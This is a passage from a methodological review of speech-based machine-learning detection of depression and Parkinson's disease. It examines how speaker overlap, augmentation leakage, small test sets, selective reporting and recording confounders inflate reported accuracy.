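| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | Fine-tuned | No | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | Fine-tuned | Yes | 66.57% | 96.49% | 88.66% |
| XLS-R and eGeMAPS | Frozen | No | 57.28% | 62.32% | 8.26% |
| XLS-R and eGeMAPS | Frozen | Yes | 59.38% | 67.09% | 6.16% |
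| XLS-R and eGeMAPS | Fine-tuned | No | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |
| XLS-R and eGeMAPS | Fine-tuned | Yes | 54.76% | 54.76% | 10.36% |

The fine-tuned last-layer model's accuracy fell by 39 percentage points when it was tested on new speakers. When the same speakers appeared in the training and test data, its accuracy was close to the 96.49% that Huang, Wang and colleagues reported for a similar model on the same corpus. Yeh and colleagues list that result among those that prompted their study. Speaker overlap can therefore produce accuracy that high, although this does not prove that it did so in the earlier study.

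Yeh and colleagues argue that models with high depression accuracy also recognize speakers well. With 38 speakers, random guessing would identify the speaker of 2.63% of segments. The XLS-R models did little better, and they gained at most eight points from speaker overlap. The relation is looser among the wav2vec models. The frozen versions without adversarial training identified speakers most accurately, at about 96%, but reached only 76% to 77% on depression. Their representation contains the speaker's identity, but a linear classifier can use only part of it. Fine-tuning changes the representation so that voices with the same label lie close together.

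Adversarial training did little to solve the problem. In the fine-tuned last-layer model, it cut speaker identification from 91% to 67%, but diagnostic accuracy with speaker overlap stayed near 95%. This is possible because the model can still match a voice to its label after losing some of the detail needed to identify the speaker. With new speakers, adversarial training raised accuracy in three of six comparisons and lowered it in the other three.

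The fine-tuned last-layer model's 58.74% is four points above the baseline of about 55% for giving the same answer every time on this test set. The best model beat that baseline by nearly 16 points. The baseline comes from an XLS-R model that almost certainly gave a constant answer. It scored exactly 54.76% in both conditions, which is 391 of 714 segments, and its listed macro-F1 of 0.7077 is exactly the F1 score for one class when a model puts all 714 segments in that class and 391 belong there. (The true macro-F1 would be half as high.) Labeling every speaker as not depressed would normally be right about 70% of the time on DAIC-WOZ, but that figure is probably not a fair comparison here because accuracy in this experiment counts segments and the 38 test speakers need not have the usual mix of depressed and non-depressed people.

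Yeh and colleagues also split the speakers only once, and a different set of 38 people could have given noticeably different results. Each participant sat for only one interview, so the overlapping segments shared the microphone, the room and the person's mood that day as well as the voice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model recognized the person or the session. This makes little difference to the conclusion for a clinic, because a new patient brings both a new voice and a new session.

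### How common the fault is

Two reviews have counted depression studies that have the same speakers in their training and test data, with different results. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, examined 66 papers that estimate a participant's PHQ-8 score from DAIC-WOZ data. At least six had this overlap. Another 16 described their methods too poorly for the reviewers to tell, so the true share is between 9% and 33%.

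Sha and colleagues examined the 25 deep-learning studies in the review by Liu and colleagues and judged, on evidence of varying strength, that 12 had data leakage or a high risk of it. For several studies, they found that the same participants appeared in training and test data, in one case by reading the published code. For another, they say only that the investigators cut recordings into 15-second pieces and "likely" distributed them across the sets. They flagged two studies because the error curves for training and validation data looked suspiciously similar, which can also happen when a model generalises well or learns very little. One of those two had a Youden's J of −0.06, slightly worse than chance, which would be odd if the model had memorised its test speakers.

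The 12 flagged studies were only slightly more accurate on average than the other 13 (82% against 80%, calculated from the values that Sha and colleagues list). But five of the six studies with accuracy of 90% or more were flagged. In three of those five, Sha and colleagues report that the same participants appeared in more than one set, although in one study this applied to only one experimental setting. The evidence of leakage in the other two is weaker. The sixth study, in which they found no sign of leakage, had the highest accuracy, 99%.

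Both teams also ran their own experiments. Sha and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the training examples and labels each new recording according to the stored examples most similar to it. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Measure | Speakers kept apart | Speaker overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.68 | 0.68 |
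| Youden's J | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Accuracy hardly changed, although sensitivity rose by 18 points. Judging from the figures, only about one test example in eight was positive, so the rise in sensitivity would by itself add only about two points to accuracy.

Danylenko and Unold trained a network to predict PHQ-8 scores from spectrograms of utterances lasting 10 to 30 seconds. They set aside a fifth of the participants for a final test. They split the rest into training and validation data 25 times by utterance, which allows the same person to appear in both sets, and 25 times by participant, which prevents this. Their main measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average score of the people tested, and negative for anything worse.

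| Data used for evaluation | Measure | Speakers kept apart | Speaker overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | R² | −0.248 | 0.256 |
| Validation data | Average error, PHQ-8 points | 4.98 | 3.60 |
| Participants set aside | R² | −0.058 | −0.250 |
| Participants set aside | Average error, PHQ-8 points | 5.00 | 5.37 |

Overlap made a useless model look moderately good on the validation data and made it worse with new people. The investigators set training to stop when the validation error stopped falling. With overlap, memorising speakers keeps lowering that error, so training can continue long after the model has stopped learning anything that helps with new people. Without overlap, the model's average error for new people was 5.00 points, close to the 5.15 points from predicting the training group's average score for everyone. Danylenko and Unold suspect that labelling every utterance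 with the whole interview's score partly explains the poor result, since many utterances may contain no sign of depression.

The effect was smaller with transcripts than with sound. The average validation error fell only from 4.76 to 4.51 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. This fits the explanation that models recognise speakers, because a transcript removes the voice.

### Leakage through augmentation

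Information about test speakers can also reach the training set through augmentation, which enlarges a small training set with altered or artificial examples. Researchers may add noise to a recording or blend two recordings into one. If they do this before splitting the data, versions of the same recording can end up in both the training and test sets.

Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026), in *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, measured this effect with a method called MixUp. They described each of 180 DAIC-WOZ participants by three lists of numbers, one each for words, face and voice. They then made artificial participants by blending one depressed and one non-depressed person:

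*x*(new) = λ × *x*(first) + (1 − λ) × *x*(second).

The new example takes the label of whichever parent contributes more. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti drew λ from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, so many blends are nearly copies of one parent. In about a quarter of all blends, the second parent contributes more than 90%.

In the correct version of the experiment, both parents of each blend came from the training data. In the deliberately faulty version, parents came from all 180 people, and the investigators used a blend for model development if its first parent was in the training group, even if its second was a test participant. With an 80/20 split and 250 blends, they would keep about 200, of which about 40 would have a parent in the test set. Some of these 40 would be near-copies of a test participant, with the correct label.

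The faulty version raised macro-F1 by 27 to 33 percentage points across four model designs, each run with five random splits. In the design that averaged separate predictions from words and face, macro-F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.82. No participant's original data appeared on both sides of the split, so a check for duplicate participant numbers would not have detected the fault.

The result shows that a statement such as "we split by participant" is incomplete unless researchers also report that they split the data before augmenting it. It does not show how many published studies augmented before splitting, and it does not measure the effect for voice alone, because all four designs combined several kinds of data. The investigators also note that the two versions were not perfectly matched. The faulty one had a varying number of artificial examples, and its validation data were contaminated too,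 which affected the choice of model.

### Sustained vowels in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's researchers often record the same person holding a vowel several times, so here too one person's recordings can end up in both the training and test data. In *Has machine learning over-promised in healthcare?*, Ge, Lueck and colleagues (2023) rebuilt three published models whose reported accuracies ranged from 93.8% to 99.1%. One was a neural network, and the other two used older methods. They tested all three on the UCI Oxford data, 195 recordings from 31 people, and on about 59,000 smartphone recordings from mPower. They first split the recordings as the original studies had, then repeated the test with each person's recordings kept together.

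Ozbolt and colleagues made the same comparison in three corpora, using only classical methods. Their mPower sample had 335 patients and 335 controls of similar age, with at most ten recordings per person. The table includes their results for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, using recordings of an "ah" vowel and one of their two sets of acoustic features. The last column gives the accuracy of assigning every recording to the larger group.

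| Study and corpus | Model | Speaker overlap | Speakers kept apart | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, UCI Oxford | Nearest neighbour | 95.6% | 77.1% | 75.4% |
| Ge and colleagues, UCI Oxford | Neural network | 91.8% | 74.3% | 75.4% |
| Ge and colleagues, UCI Oxford | Support vector machine | 94.5% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Ge and colleagues, mPower | Nearest neighbour | 72.4% | 65.8% | 62.6% |
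| Ge and colleagues, mPower | Neural network | 72.8% | 69.5% | 62.6% |
| Ge and colleagues, mPower | Support vector machine | 74.9% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Ozbolt and colleagues, mPower | Random forest | 75.4% | 62.4% | about 50% |
| Ozbolt and colleagues, NeuroVoz | Random forest | 85.4% | 72.2% | 51% |
| Ozbolt and colleagues, Italian corpus | Random forest | 99.0% | 99.0% | 56% |

On the UCI data, the models lost almost all of their advantage over a constant answer when no speaker appeared in both the training and test data. The AUROC fell from 0.95–0.98 to 0.66–0.67, so some signal remained. When Ge and colleagues also made the two groups equal in size, so that guessing would give 50%, accuracy was between 62% and 69%. They then corrected for age and sex as well. To check whether having less data explained the falls, they discarded recordings at random until as few remained as after all the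 corrections. This lowered performance by only about five points on the UCI data and one on mPower. When speakers did overlap, Ge and colleagues obtained a range that includes the 92.11% that do Sacramento and colleagues reported for measurements from the same 31 people.

The effect of speaker overlap depends on the model, as it did in the experiment by Yeh and colleagues. In the mPower sample of Ozbolt and colleagues, overlap raised the random forest's accuracy by 13 points, but the accuracy of a linear support vector machine on the same features fell from 53.7% to 51.1%. The type of split is especially important in deep learning because more powerful networks have more capacity to memorise voices, whereas a single linear boundary cannot memorise 670 of them.

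The Italian corpus is the exception. Accuracy was about 99% whether or not speakers overlapped, so overlap is not needed to explain the 98.65% that do Sacramento and colleagues reported. Ozbolt and colleagues note that patients in this corpus have more obvious voice problems than those in the other two, and that their models for it relied more on measures of voice quality than on features that carry a lot of information about the speaker's identity. Differences in how the groups were recorded could also produce high accuracy, and a speaker-independent split would not remove them. Speaker overlap cannot explain the 97.4% that Zahir and colleagues reported for Korean patients, because they split the data by person rather than by recording.

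### Testing for recognition by shuffling the labels

A fall in accuracy after a change of split is indirect evidence that a model was recognising people. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a more direct test. They call the problem identity confounding, because a person's identity is linked both to the recording and to the label. The test has four steps:

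1. Train and test a model on the real labels with a random split of recordings, and note its AUROC.
2. Shuffle the labels among people, so that some patients become "controls" and some controls become "patients". All recordings from one person receive the same new label.
3. Train and test the model again on the shuffled labels, with the same split of recordings.
4. Repeat the shuffling and training many times, here 1,000, and look at the distribution of AUROC values.

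Shuffling breaks the link between voice and disease but leaves the link between voice and person intact. If the model could not recognise people, the AUROC values would centre on 0.5. Any performance above that comes from recognition. The distribution also provides a test of whether the model learned something about the disease in addition. The *p*-value is the share of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real labels:

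*p* = (number of shuffled runs with AUROC ≥ real AUROC) / (number of shuffled runs).

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied this test to voice recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 controls in mPower, matched by age, each with at least 100 recordings. The AUROC values with shuffled labels centred on 0.95, and the value with the real labels fell in the middle of that distribution, so the model did no better with real diagnoses than with shuffled ones. But on finger-tapping data from 22 people, the model did better with the real labels than with almost all of the shuffled ones, so it had learned something about Parkinson's disease as well as about the individual people.

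In repeats of the voice test with 42 and 240 people, performance on shuffled labels fell as the number of people grew, because each voice is harder to identify among more speakers. This may help explain why having the same speakers in the training and test data mattered less in Ge and colleagues' large mPower sample than in the 31-person UCI set. The shuffled-label study also found identity confounding in the UCI data.

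The test shows that a high AUROC from this design is not evidence that the model detects Parkinson's disease. The recordings may still contain signs of the disease. But when recognizing the speaker alone gives an AUROC of 0.95, those signs can improve the score only slightly, so training does little to make the model learn them.

*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the method, adds a formal test of whether the model recognizes individual speakers. The test compares the median AUROC from the shuffled-label runs with medians obtained after also shuffling the recordings' features among all recordings, which destroys the link between voice and person. It requires a lot of computation because each shuffle of the features needs a full set of label shuffles.

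### New patients and known patients

The shuffled-label test grew out of a dispute over how to split medical data into training and test sets. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued that the test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the patients the system will be used on. For diagnosing new patients, this calls for a "subject-wise" split, which puts all of a person's data in the same set. A "record-wise" split assigns each measurement to a set at random. Chaibub Neto and colleagues report that a literature review by Saeb and colleagues found that 28 of 62 papers with repeated measurements had used record-wise splits for diagnosis.

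*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* accepts that models can confuse identity with diagnosis but disputes that subject-wise splitting is a general remedy. The objection concerns small, varied groups. Suppose that some patients in a corpus have breathy voices and others have normal voices with blurred consonants. If a subject-wise split puts nearly all the breathy patients in the test set, the model has few such voices to learn from and makes more errors than one trained on a fuller range of patients. On this view, a gap between the two splits might reflect poor training under the subject-wise split rather than inflated results under the record-wise one.

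The shuffled-label results answer part of this objection, because a poor range of training patients cannot explain an AUROC of 0.95 on diagnoses that the investigators had shuffled. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found signs of the problem that Little described, so both explanations can be true of the same data. A record-wise result can be too high, and a subject-wise result from a few dozen people can be lower than a model trained on thousands would achieve. The remedy for the low estimate is to recruit more people, since letting speakers appear in both the training and test sets would raise it without measuring how the model performs on new people.

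Little's explanation is slightly more plausible for Yeh and colleagues' experiment. They kept the number of training segments constant, but the 38 test speakers might have differed in some relevant way from the 151 others. Such a difference seems unlikely to account for a 39-point gap, but measuring its contribution would require repeating the experiment with different divisions of the speakers.

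Saeb and colleagues' principle also implies that overlap is right for monitoring, where a patient's earlier recordings are available. Researchers should then train the model on those recordings and test whether it can predict if the patient's state has changed by a later visit. Parkinson's disease does not go away, so a test of whether someone has it should not allow overlap, though a test of whether symptoms are getting worse could.

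Yeh and colleagues describe their overlap condition as a simulation of "repeated diagnosis", in which a patient's past recordings are available for training. It simulates follow-up poorly because the "past" recordings came from the same interview as the test segments and always had the same label. The model was therefore never tested on a patient who had recovered or relapsed between recordings.

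Even with real follow-up data, a system can score well by recalling each patient's old label. If 100 patients are recorded twice, three months apart, and 80 are in the same state both times, a system that recognises each voice and repeats the earlier label will be 80% accurate. It will also miss all 20 changes, which monitoring is supposed to catch. Investigators therefore need to compare a monitoring system with one that only repeats earlier labels, and report its accuracy separately for the patients who changed. The shuffled-label test does not apply directly here, because it assumes one label per person. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that a restricted form of shuffling might work for people with several labels, but they left that to future research.

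## Small datasets and the choice of the best result

Even with a speaker-independent split, which tests a model on people it wasn't trained on, chance alone can make a reported result much too high or too low, because speech corpora are small and the part kept for testing is smaller still. Published results tend to be too high because investigators usually try many versions of a model and report the best.

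### The precision of a test on 56 people

The official test set of E-DAIC has 56 people, 17 of them depressed according to the PHQ-8. Suppose a model flags 14 of the 17. Its sensitivity is 82%, but a different 17 depressed people would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. Wilson's formula suits small groups:

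centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 14/17 and *n* = 17, the centre is 0.764 and the half-width is 0.174, so the interval runs from 59% to 94%. The test would miss about four in ten depressed people at the lower end and one in sixteen at the upper end. The specificity estimate is somewhat more precise because the test set includes 39 people who are not depressed. A model that correctly identified 32 of them would also have a specificity of 82%, but with an interval from 67% to 91%.

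Each depressed person in this test set accounts for almost six percentage points of sensitivity, so a model that scores six points higher than another may have correctly identified only one more person.

Other test sets are smaller. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* had 45 usable test interviews from DAIC-WOZ, 14 of them with depressed participants. In *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection*, Pattanayak, Chou and colleagues (2026) made their own splits and tested on 23 people from E-DAIC, six of them depressed, and on 10 from MODMA. Their best accuracy on MODMA was 90%, or nine out of ten people, which has an exact 95% confidence interval of about 55% to almost 100%.

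Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many people. To estimate a sensitivity of 82% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, investigators would need about 1.96² × 0.82 × 0.18 / 0.05² = 227 depressed people. If 30% of participants were depressed, as in the E-DAIC test set, they would have to test about 750 people, nearly three times as many as the whole corpus contains.

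### Why segments do not add people

Cutting recordings into segments seems to get around this. If each of the 17 depressed speakers supplied 32 segments, the test would contain 544 segments from depressed people. If each segment counted as a separate case, the interval around 82% would narrow to between 79% and 85%.

That interval is far too narrow, because a model tends to be right or wrong about most of a person's segments together. A depressed man who talks quickly and with lively pitch will do so for much of the interview. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with the formula

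effective number = *N* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ),

where *N* is the number of people, *m* the number of segments from each, and ρ the correlation between results for segments from the same person. If ρ is 0.5, the 544 segments carry as much information as 33 independent ones. Cutting the recordings more finely hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed *N*/ρ, which here is 34.

There is reason to expect speech samples from the same speaker to be highly correlated. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (2026) reports that the melody and timing of speech depend more on who is talking than on how severe their depression or PTSD is. One of the corpora in that study has 551,759 words but only 99 speakers.

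### Many versions, one reported result

Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70%. On a test of 56 people, their scores will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/56), or about six percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 81%. On a test of 1,000 people, it would average only 73%. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real models share many of their mistakes, but it can occur without dishonesty or speaker overlap.

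Twenty versions of a model is not many, because each combination of input features, number of layers, learning rate and cut-off that investigators try gives another one. Even a fixed design produces different models, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both the starting weights and the order.

Pattanayak and colleagues examined these choices by combining six frozen speech models with six ways of merging a speaker's segments into one decision, and training every combination on both corpora. Of the 72 resulting models, 24 gave every test speaker the same answer. They then retrained a few combinations with three different seeds, keeping the same split of speakers. On the 23 E-DAIC speakers, one recurrent network had an accuracy of 61%, 39% or 43%, depending on the seed. A transformer reached 65% with one seed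 and 26% with the other two, which is the accuracy obtained by labelling every speaker depressed.

Results also depend on which stage of training is reported. Training goes through the data many times, and the network changes slightly with each pass, or epoch. For the 72 combinations, Pattanayak and colleagues reported the epoch that scored best on the test speakers, which they acknowledge makes the results optimistic. For the repeats, they chose the epoch using separate validation speakers. The recurrent network never gave everyone the same answer in the original comparison, but in the repeats with one of the speech models on MODMA, it did so with two of the three seeds. They attribute this to the seed, but one of the two failures used the original seed. That failure is more likely to have come from the stricter choice of epoch or the smaller training set that went with it.

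This tuning is acceptable if the reported score comes from people whose data were not used for it. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, for example, used 33 development interviews to set the cut-off and to decide how much weight to give voice, words and timing. Voice received a weight of zero. Only 12 of the 33 participants were depressed, so a score on the same interviews would largely measure how well the settings suited those 12 people.

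Many studies report that kind of score. Of the 66 DAIC-WOZ papers that Danylenko and Unold assessed, only 20 (30.3%) gave results for a held-out test set. The rest relied on validation data, which researchers often also use to choose the model. In 54 papers (81.8%), the result came from a single run. Sha and colleagues found that only one of the 25 depression studies they examined used several seeds. In their own nearest-neighbour experiment, accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 over 50 seeds. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no random starting weights, so this spread probably reflects which speakers were assigned to the test set.

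Some recent work is more careful. *ParaCalib* (2026), a study of depression detection, repeats every experiment with five random seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation. On MODMA, it also chooses the model within each round of cross-validation, where each group of participants takes a turn as the test set, so the held-out participants don't influence the choice. The standard deviation over seeds still covers only part of the uncertainty. If all five runs are tested on the same few dozen speakers, their scores can vary little while the confidence interval for new speakers remains wide.

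### A test of rankings on E-DAIC

Researchers often use the official E-DAIC test set to decide which of two methods is better. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, checked whether it can support such comparisons. They built 96 models from eight combinations of voice, video and text, two ways of summarising each interview and six fairly simple learning methods. They calculated each model's macro-F1, averaged over three seeds, first by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test set and then on the 56 people in it.

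The models' rankings in cross-validation and on the official test agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The best model in cross-validation came 20th on the official test, where the top model was one that had ranked 41st in cross-validation. No model was in the top three of both rankings. About a quarter of all pairs of models were in the opposite order in the two rankings.

Ishikawa and Duke then tested how much the winner's first place depended on which 56 people were in the test set. They used the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by picking 56 people at random from the test set, allowing the same person to appear more than once. They ranked all 96 models again on each of 4,000 such resamples. The official winner came first in only 32.3% of them and ranked between 1st and 19th in 95%.

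The rankings may also disagree for reasons other than chance. Ishikawa and Duke note that the official test set differs systematically from the rest of the corpus. Most of the ranked models were also simpler than the competitive deep networks on E-DAIC, and many used video or text. But having so few people in the test set makes a deep voice network's score just as uncertain, and that score also varies between random seeds. A lead of two or three points on this test set is therefore weak evidence that a model is "state of the art".

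One remedy is to use every participant as a test case once. Ishikawa and Duke did this with a model that used interview transcripts, training it 275 times and leaving out a different person each time. The model identified 54 of the 86 depressed participants, a sensitivity of 63%. The 95% interval, from 52% to 72%, is a little over half as wide as the interval for 14 out of 17.

### Two near-perfect results in Parkinson's disease

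The same problem affects some of the highest figures for Parkinson's disease. In *Deep Learning and Artificial Intelligence Applied to Model Speech and Language*, Escobar-Grisales, Ríos-Urrego and Orozco-Arroyave (2023) discuss an earlier claim of 98.61% accuracy on PC-GITA, the corpus of 50 patients and 50 controls. The system applied a 101-layer image network and an LSTM to mel spectrograms. Escobar-Grisales and colleagues call the result over-optimistic because its developers chose the hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, by their performance on the test set. The developers also did not state whether they kept the speakers in the training and test sets separate. Escobar-Grisales and colleagues' own best speech model reached 88% on 165 Colombian speakers, although with different recordings and a different task.

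Testing a system only on speakers absent from its training data does not remove the problem. Ali, Javeed and colleagues (2024), in *Parkinson's disease detection based on features refinement through L1 regularized SVM*, criticised earlier studies for speaker overlap and tested their own system by leaving out one person at a time. A support vector machine selected the most useful voice measurements, and a deep network classified them. The investigators searched a grid of settings for both and reported the best result, which was 100% accuracy on both the UCI Oxford data and a second public set of 20 patients and 20 healthy people. Neighbouring settings gave 95% to 97.5% on the second set.

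The second set came with recordings of 28 further patients, made under the same conditions. These patients recorded only sustained vowels, so Ali and colleagues retrained the network on vowels. With the settings that had scored 100%, it recognised 20 of the 28 patients, or 71%. Other settings gave between 64% and 79%. The 95% confidence intervals for the two sensitivities barely overlap (84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and 53% to 85% for 20 out of 28), so the drop is unlikely to be due only to which patients happened to take part. Choosing the settings that scored best probably contributed, and the switch to vowels might have too.

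Ali and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. Recognition rose to between 93% and 100%, and they recommend 96.42% as the fair figure because it belongs to the settings chosen earlier. But they added dropout after seeing the poor results on these same 28 patients, so the patients were no longer an independent test. The group also contained no healthy people, so a program that labelled everyone ill would have scored 100%.

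### Comparison with predicting the average

Comparing a model with a simple baseline can show that the model is weak when its error alone does not. When tested on people who were not in its training data, Danylenko and Unold's voice model had an average error of about five PHQ-8 points, similar to the errors reported in several of the better-documented papers in their review. In the three of those papers that gave results for a held-out test set, the errors were between 3.66 and 5.42 points, and the smallest came from a text model that also used the interviewer's questions.

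An error of five points on a scale from 0 to 24 is enough to turn a score of 7 into 12, which is on the other side of the usual cut-off. Giving every person the training group's average score, without using their recordings, produces about the same error.

Danylenko and Unold conclude that their model did worse than a mean predictor. This is true if the predictor uses the test group's average, but in practice only the training group's average would be available. A predictor using that average had an R² of −0.100, very slightly worse than the model's −0.058. The difference in average error, 0.15 points, is too small to matter to a patient or a doctor.

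### Accuracy and sample size across studies

If small tests and selective reporting inflate results, small studies should report higher accuracy than large ones. This would reverse the usual pattern in machine learning, where a model trained on more people should do at least as well as one trained on fewer.

In *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?*, Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in dementia research. They gathered 77 studies from three earlier reviews and analysed 59 classifiers that separated healthy speakers from people with Alzheimer's disease or other cognitive impairment. Reported accuracy fell by four percentage points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of sample size. If they used the natural logarithm, the usual default in statistical software, accuracy was about nine points lower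 when the sample was ten times as large.

Berisha and colleagues propose two causes. The first is overfitting, which here includes repeatedly using one small dataset to choose features and settings. The second is publication bias. When several teams work with small samples, their results vary widely, and the teams that get high accuracy are more likely to publish.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, turned this explanation into a formula. With *n* participants, the accuracy a team measures is

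*y* = *A* + α*n*^β + *w*.

*A* is the accuracy that models would approach with unlimited data. Since α and β are negative, the second term is a penalty that shrinks as *n* grows. The last term, *w*, is random. Its mean, ζ/√*n*, represents overfitting, and its standard deviation is *c*/√*n*. A team publishes only if *y* exceeds some threshold.

One of their simulations uses *A* = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and *c* = 0.50. The table shows what these values imply for two sample sizes if teams publish only results above 80%, a threshold chosen here for illustration.

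| | 50 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 72% | 77% |
| Average measured accuracy | 78% | 79% |
| Average published accuracy | 85% | 81% |

As sample size grows, true accuracy rises and published accuracy falls. Saidi and colleagues also estimated *A* from published results and compared the estimates with later large studies of brain scans. The accuracies in the large studies fell within the estimated ranges for Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. For autism, the large study reported 75%, below the estimated range of 80% to 93%. The correction is therefore a rough guide and may not remove all of the overestimation.

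The evidence for Parkinson's disease is weaker. Among 209 studies using voice, gait, brain scans and other data, Pinto Neto and Pinho found a rank correlation of −0.22 between sample size and accuracy. The median sample in their review was 105 people. The correlation was −0.38 in studies that used cross-validation and −0.01 in those with a single held-out set. Publication bias alone would not predict this difference, because results from small held-out sets vary especially widely, and publishing only the best of them should also produce a negative correlation. Repeated tuning on the same cross-validation data might explain the difference, but the two groups of studies could also differ in other ways.

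*Recommendations and future directions for supervised machine learning in psychiatry* cites a correlation of −0.32 between sample size and balanced accuracy in depression research that was not about speech. The correlation fell just short of statistical significance. The paper also notes that small studies may recruit patients who resemble one another, which makes the task easier. *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* supports chance as an explanation. It drew samples of different sizes from one large dataset of brain scans, so differences in recruitment could not explain the results. Small samples still produced misleadingly high results more often, mainly because the test sets were small. A test set of 100 people already reduced the risk.

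### How many speakers are enough, and for what

The most direct evidence on dataset size for depression models comes from *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (Rutowski, Harati and colleagues, 2025), a study from the voice-analysis company Ellipsis Health. The study used more than 65,000 spoken answers to questions about topics such as home life, each about 80 seconds long and labelled with the speaker's PHQ-8 score. No speaker appeared in more than one set. The investigators drew training sets of 200 to 51,000 answers and test sets of 200 to 7,000, and ran 25 experiments for each pair of sizes.

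They recommend at least 2,000 answers for training and 1,000 for testing, with no fewer than 200 in the smaller class. These minimums suit their text model better than their voice model. The voice model's average AUROC rose appreciably only with 20,000 training answers. Even then, the test set needed 5,000 answers to keep the AUROC within 2.5% of its average (for example, between 0.68 and 0.72 around an average of 0.70). The true requirements may be higher, because every experiment used the same 7,000 answers for development, and few teams have that many.

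Rutowski and colleagues measured the size of their datasets in answers rather than speakers. Their training pool held 6,579 speakers, so if speakers contributed similar numbers of answers, a random draw of 2,000 answers would include roughly 1,700 people, and a draw of 20,000 answers would include more than 6,000. By the same reasoning, 1,000 test answers would come from about 700 people. DAIC-WOZ has 189 participants. Recording them for longer would be a poor substitute for recruiting more, since the same group had found earlier that a voice model learns more from many speakers than from a few when the total amount of speech is fixed. The exact numbers would differ for other models and languages.

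A corpus of several thousand speakers would make estimates precise and results less dependent on the seed. It would also reduce the role of chance in the best result, though teams that keep tuning on one public test set can eventually overfit even a large one. A larger corpus does not correct errors that affect every recording in the same way. If a team recorded patients in a quiet clinic and controls at home, a hundred times as many participants would make the confidence interval ten times narrower, but the result would still measure how well the model tells a clinic from a home. A large training set also doesn't guarantee good results for people unlike those in it. The models of Rutowski and colleagues performed less well on residents of a Californian retirement community, whose average age was 64, than on the younger population they were trained on.

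## Control groups and cues that are not disease

A network trained on patients and healthy controls can separate them by anything that differs between the groups' recordings. A factor other than the disease, such as age or microphone, is a confounder if it differs between the groups and affects the recording. The network can use the resulting cue as a shortcut, which predicts the label within one corpus but is not a sign of the disease. A speaker-independent split stops a model from recognising individual voices, but it does not remove shortcuts, because recordings of new speakers from the same corpus contain the same cues.

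### How the groups come to differ

Studies usually recruit patients through a clinic and controls from whatever sources are available. *X-vectors* (2020), a study of early Parkinson's disease, recorded patients in consultation rooms at a Paris hospital but some controls at home or in their offices. It used the same microphone and sound card everywhere, so a classifier could not separate the groups by equipment, but it could still use differences in room echo.

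The 34 patients and 34 controls in *Parkinsonian Chinese Speech Analysis towards Automatic Classification of Parkinson's Disease* (2021) used a variety of phones, and the patients were older. The men with Parkinson's disease averaged 57 years old and the male controls 41, while the women with the disease averaged 58 and the female controls 49. The investigators noticed the mismatch but cited an earlier study as proof that age and sex are irrelevant to speech abnormalities. However, Rusz and colleagues found that a harsh voice and slow syllables go with age whether or not the speaker is ill, which suggests that age does matter.

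Medication can also distinguish patients from controls. In the Quebec corpus behind *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection* (2025), all 208 patients and 52 controls wore a headset microphone in a quiet room, but most of the patients had taken their Parkinson's medication beforehand. The investigators cite evidence that these drugs have only limited effects on speech. Accent would also be a cue if the patients came from one region and the controls from another.

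The risk is greatest when patients and controls come from separate corpora, as in some studies criticised in *Things to Consider When Automatically Detecting Parkinson's Disease*. A model can then tell the groups apart by sampling rate or background noise. For *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection* (2024), investigators added different noise to each group's clean PC-GITA recordings, for example kitchen noise for the controls and living-room noise for the patients. The paper reports that such a difference causes problems for current models even when the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise.

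### Age in a self-recruited sample

The mPower study recruited people through a smartphone app, and most of the volunteers without Parkinson's disease were young. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous digital biomarker integration out-performs patient self-reports in predicting Parkinson's disease*, list the ages of participants who took the app's finger-tapping test and reported whether they had a diagnosis:

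| Age | Parkinson's disease | No Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|---|
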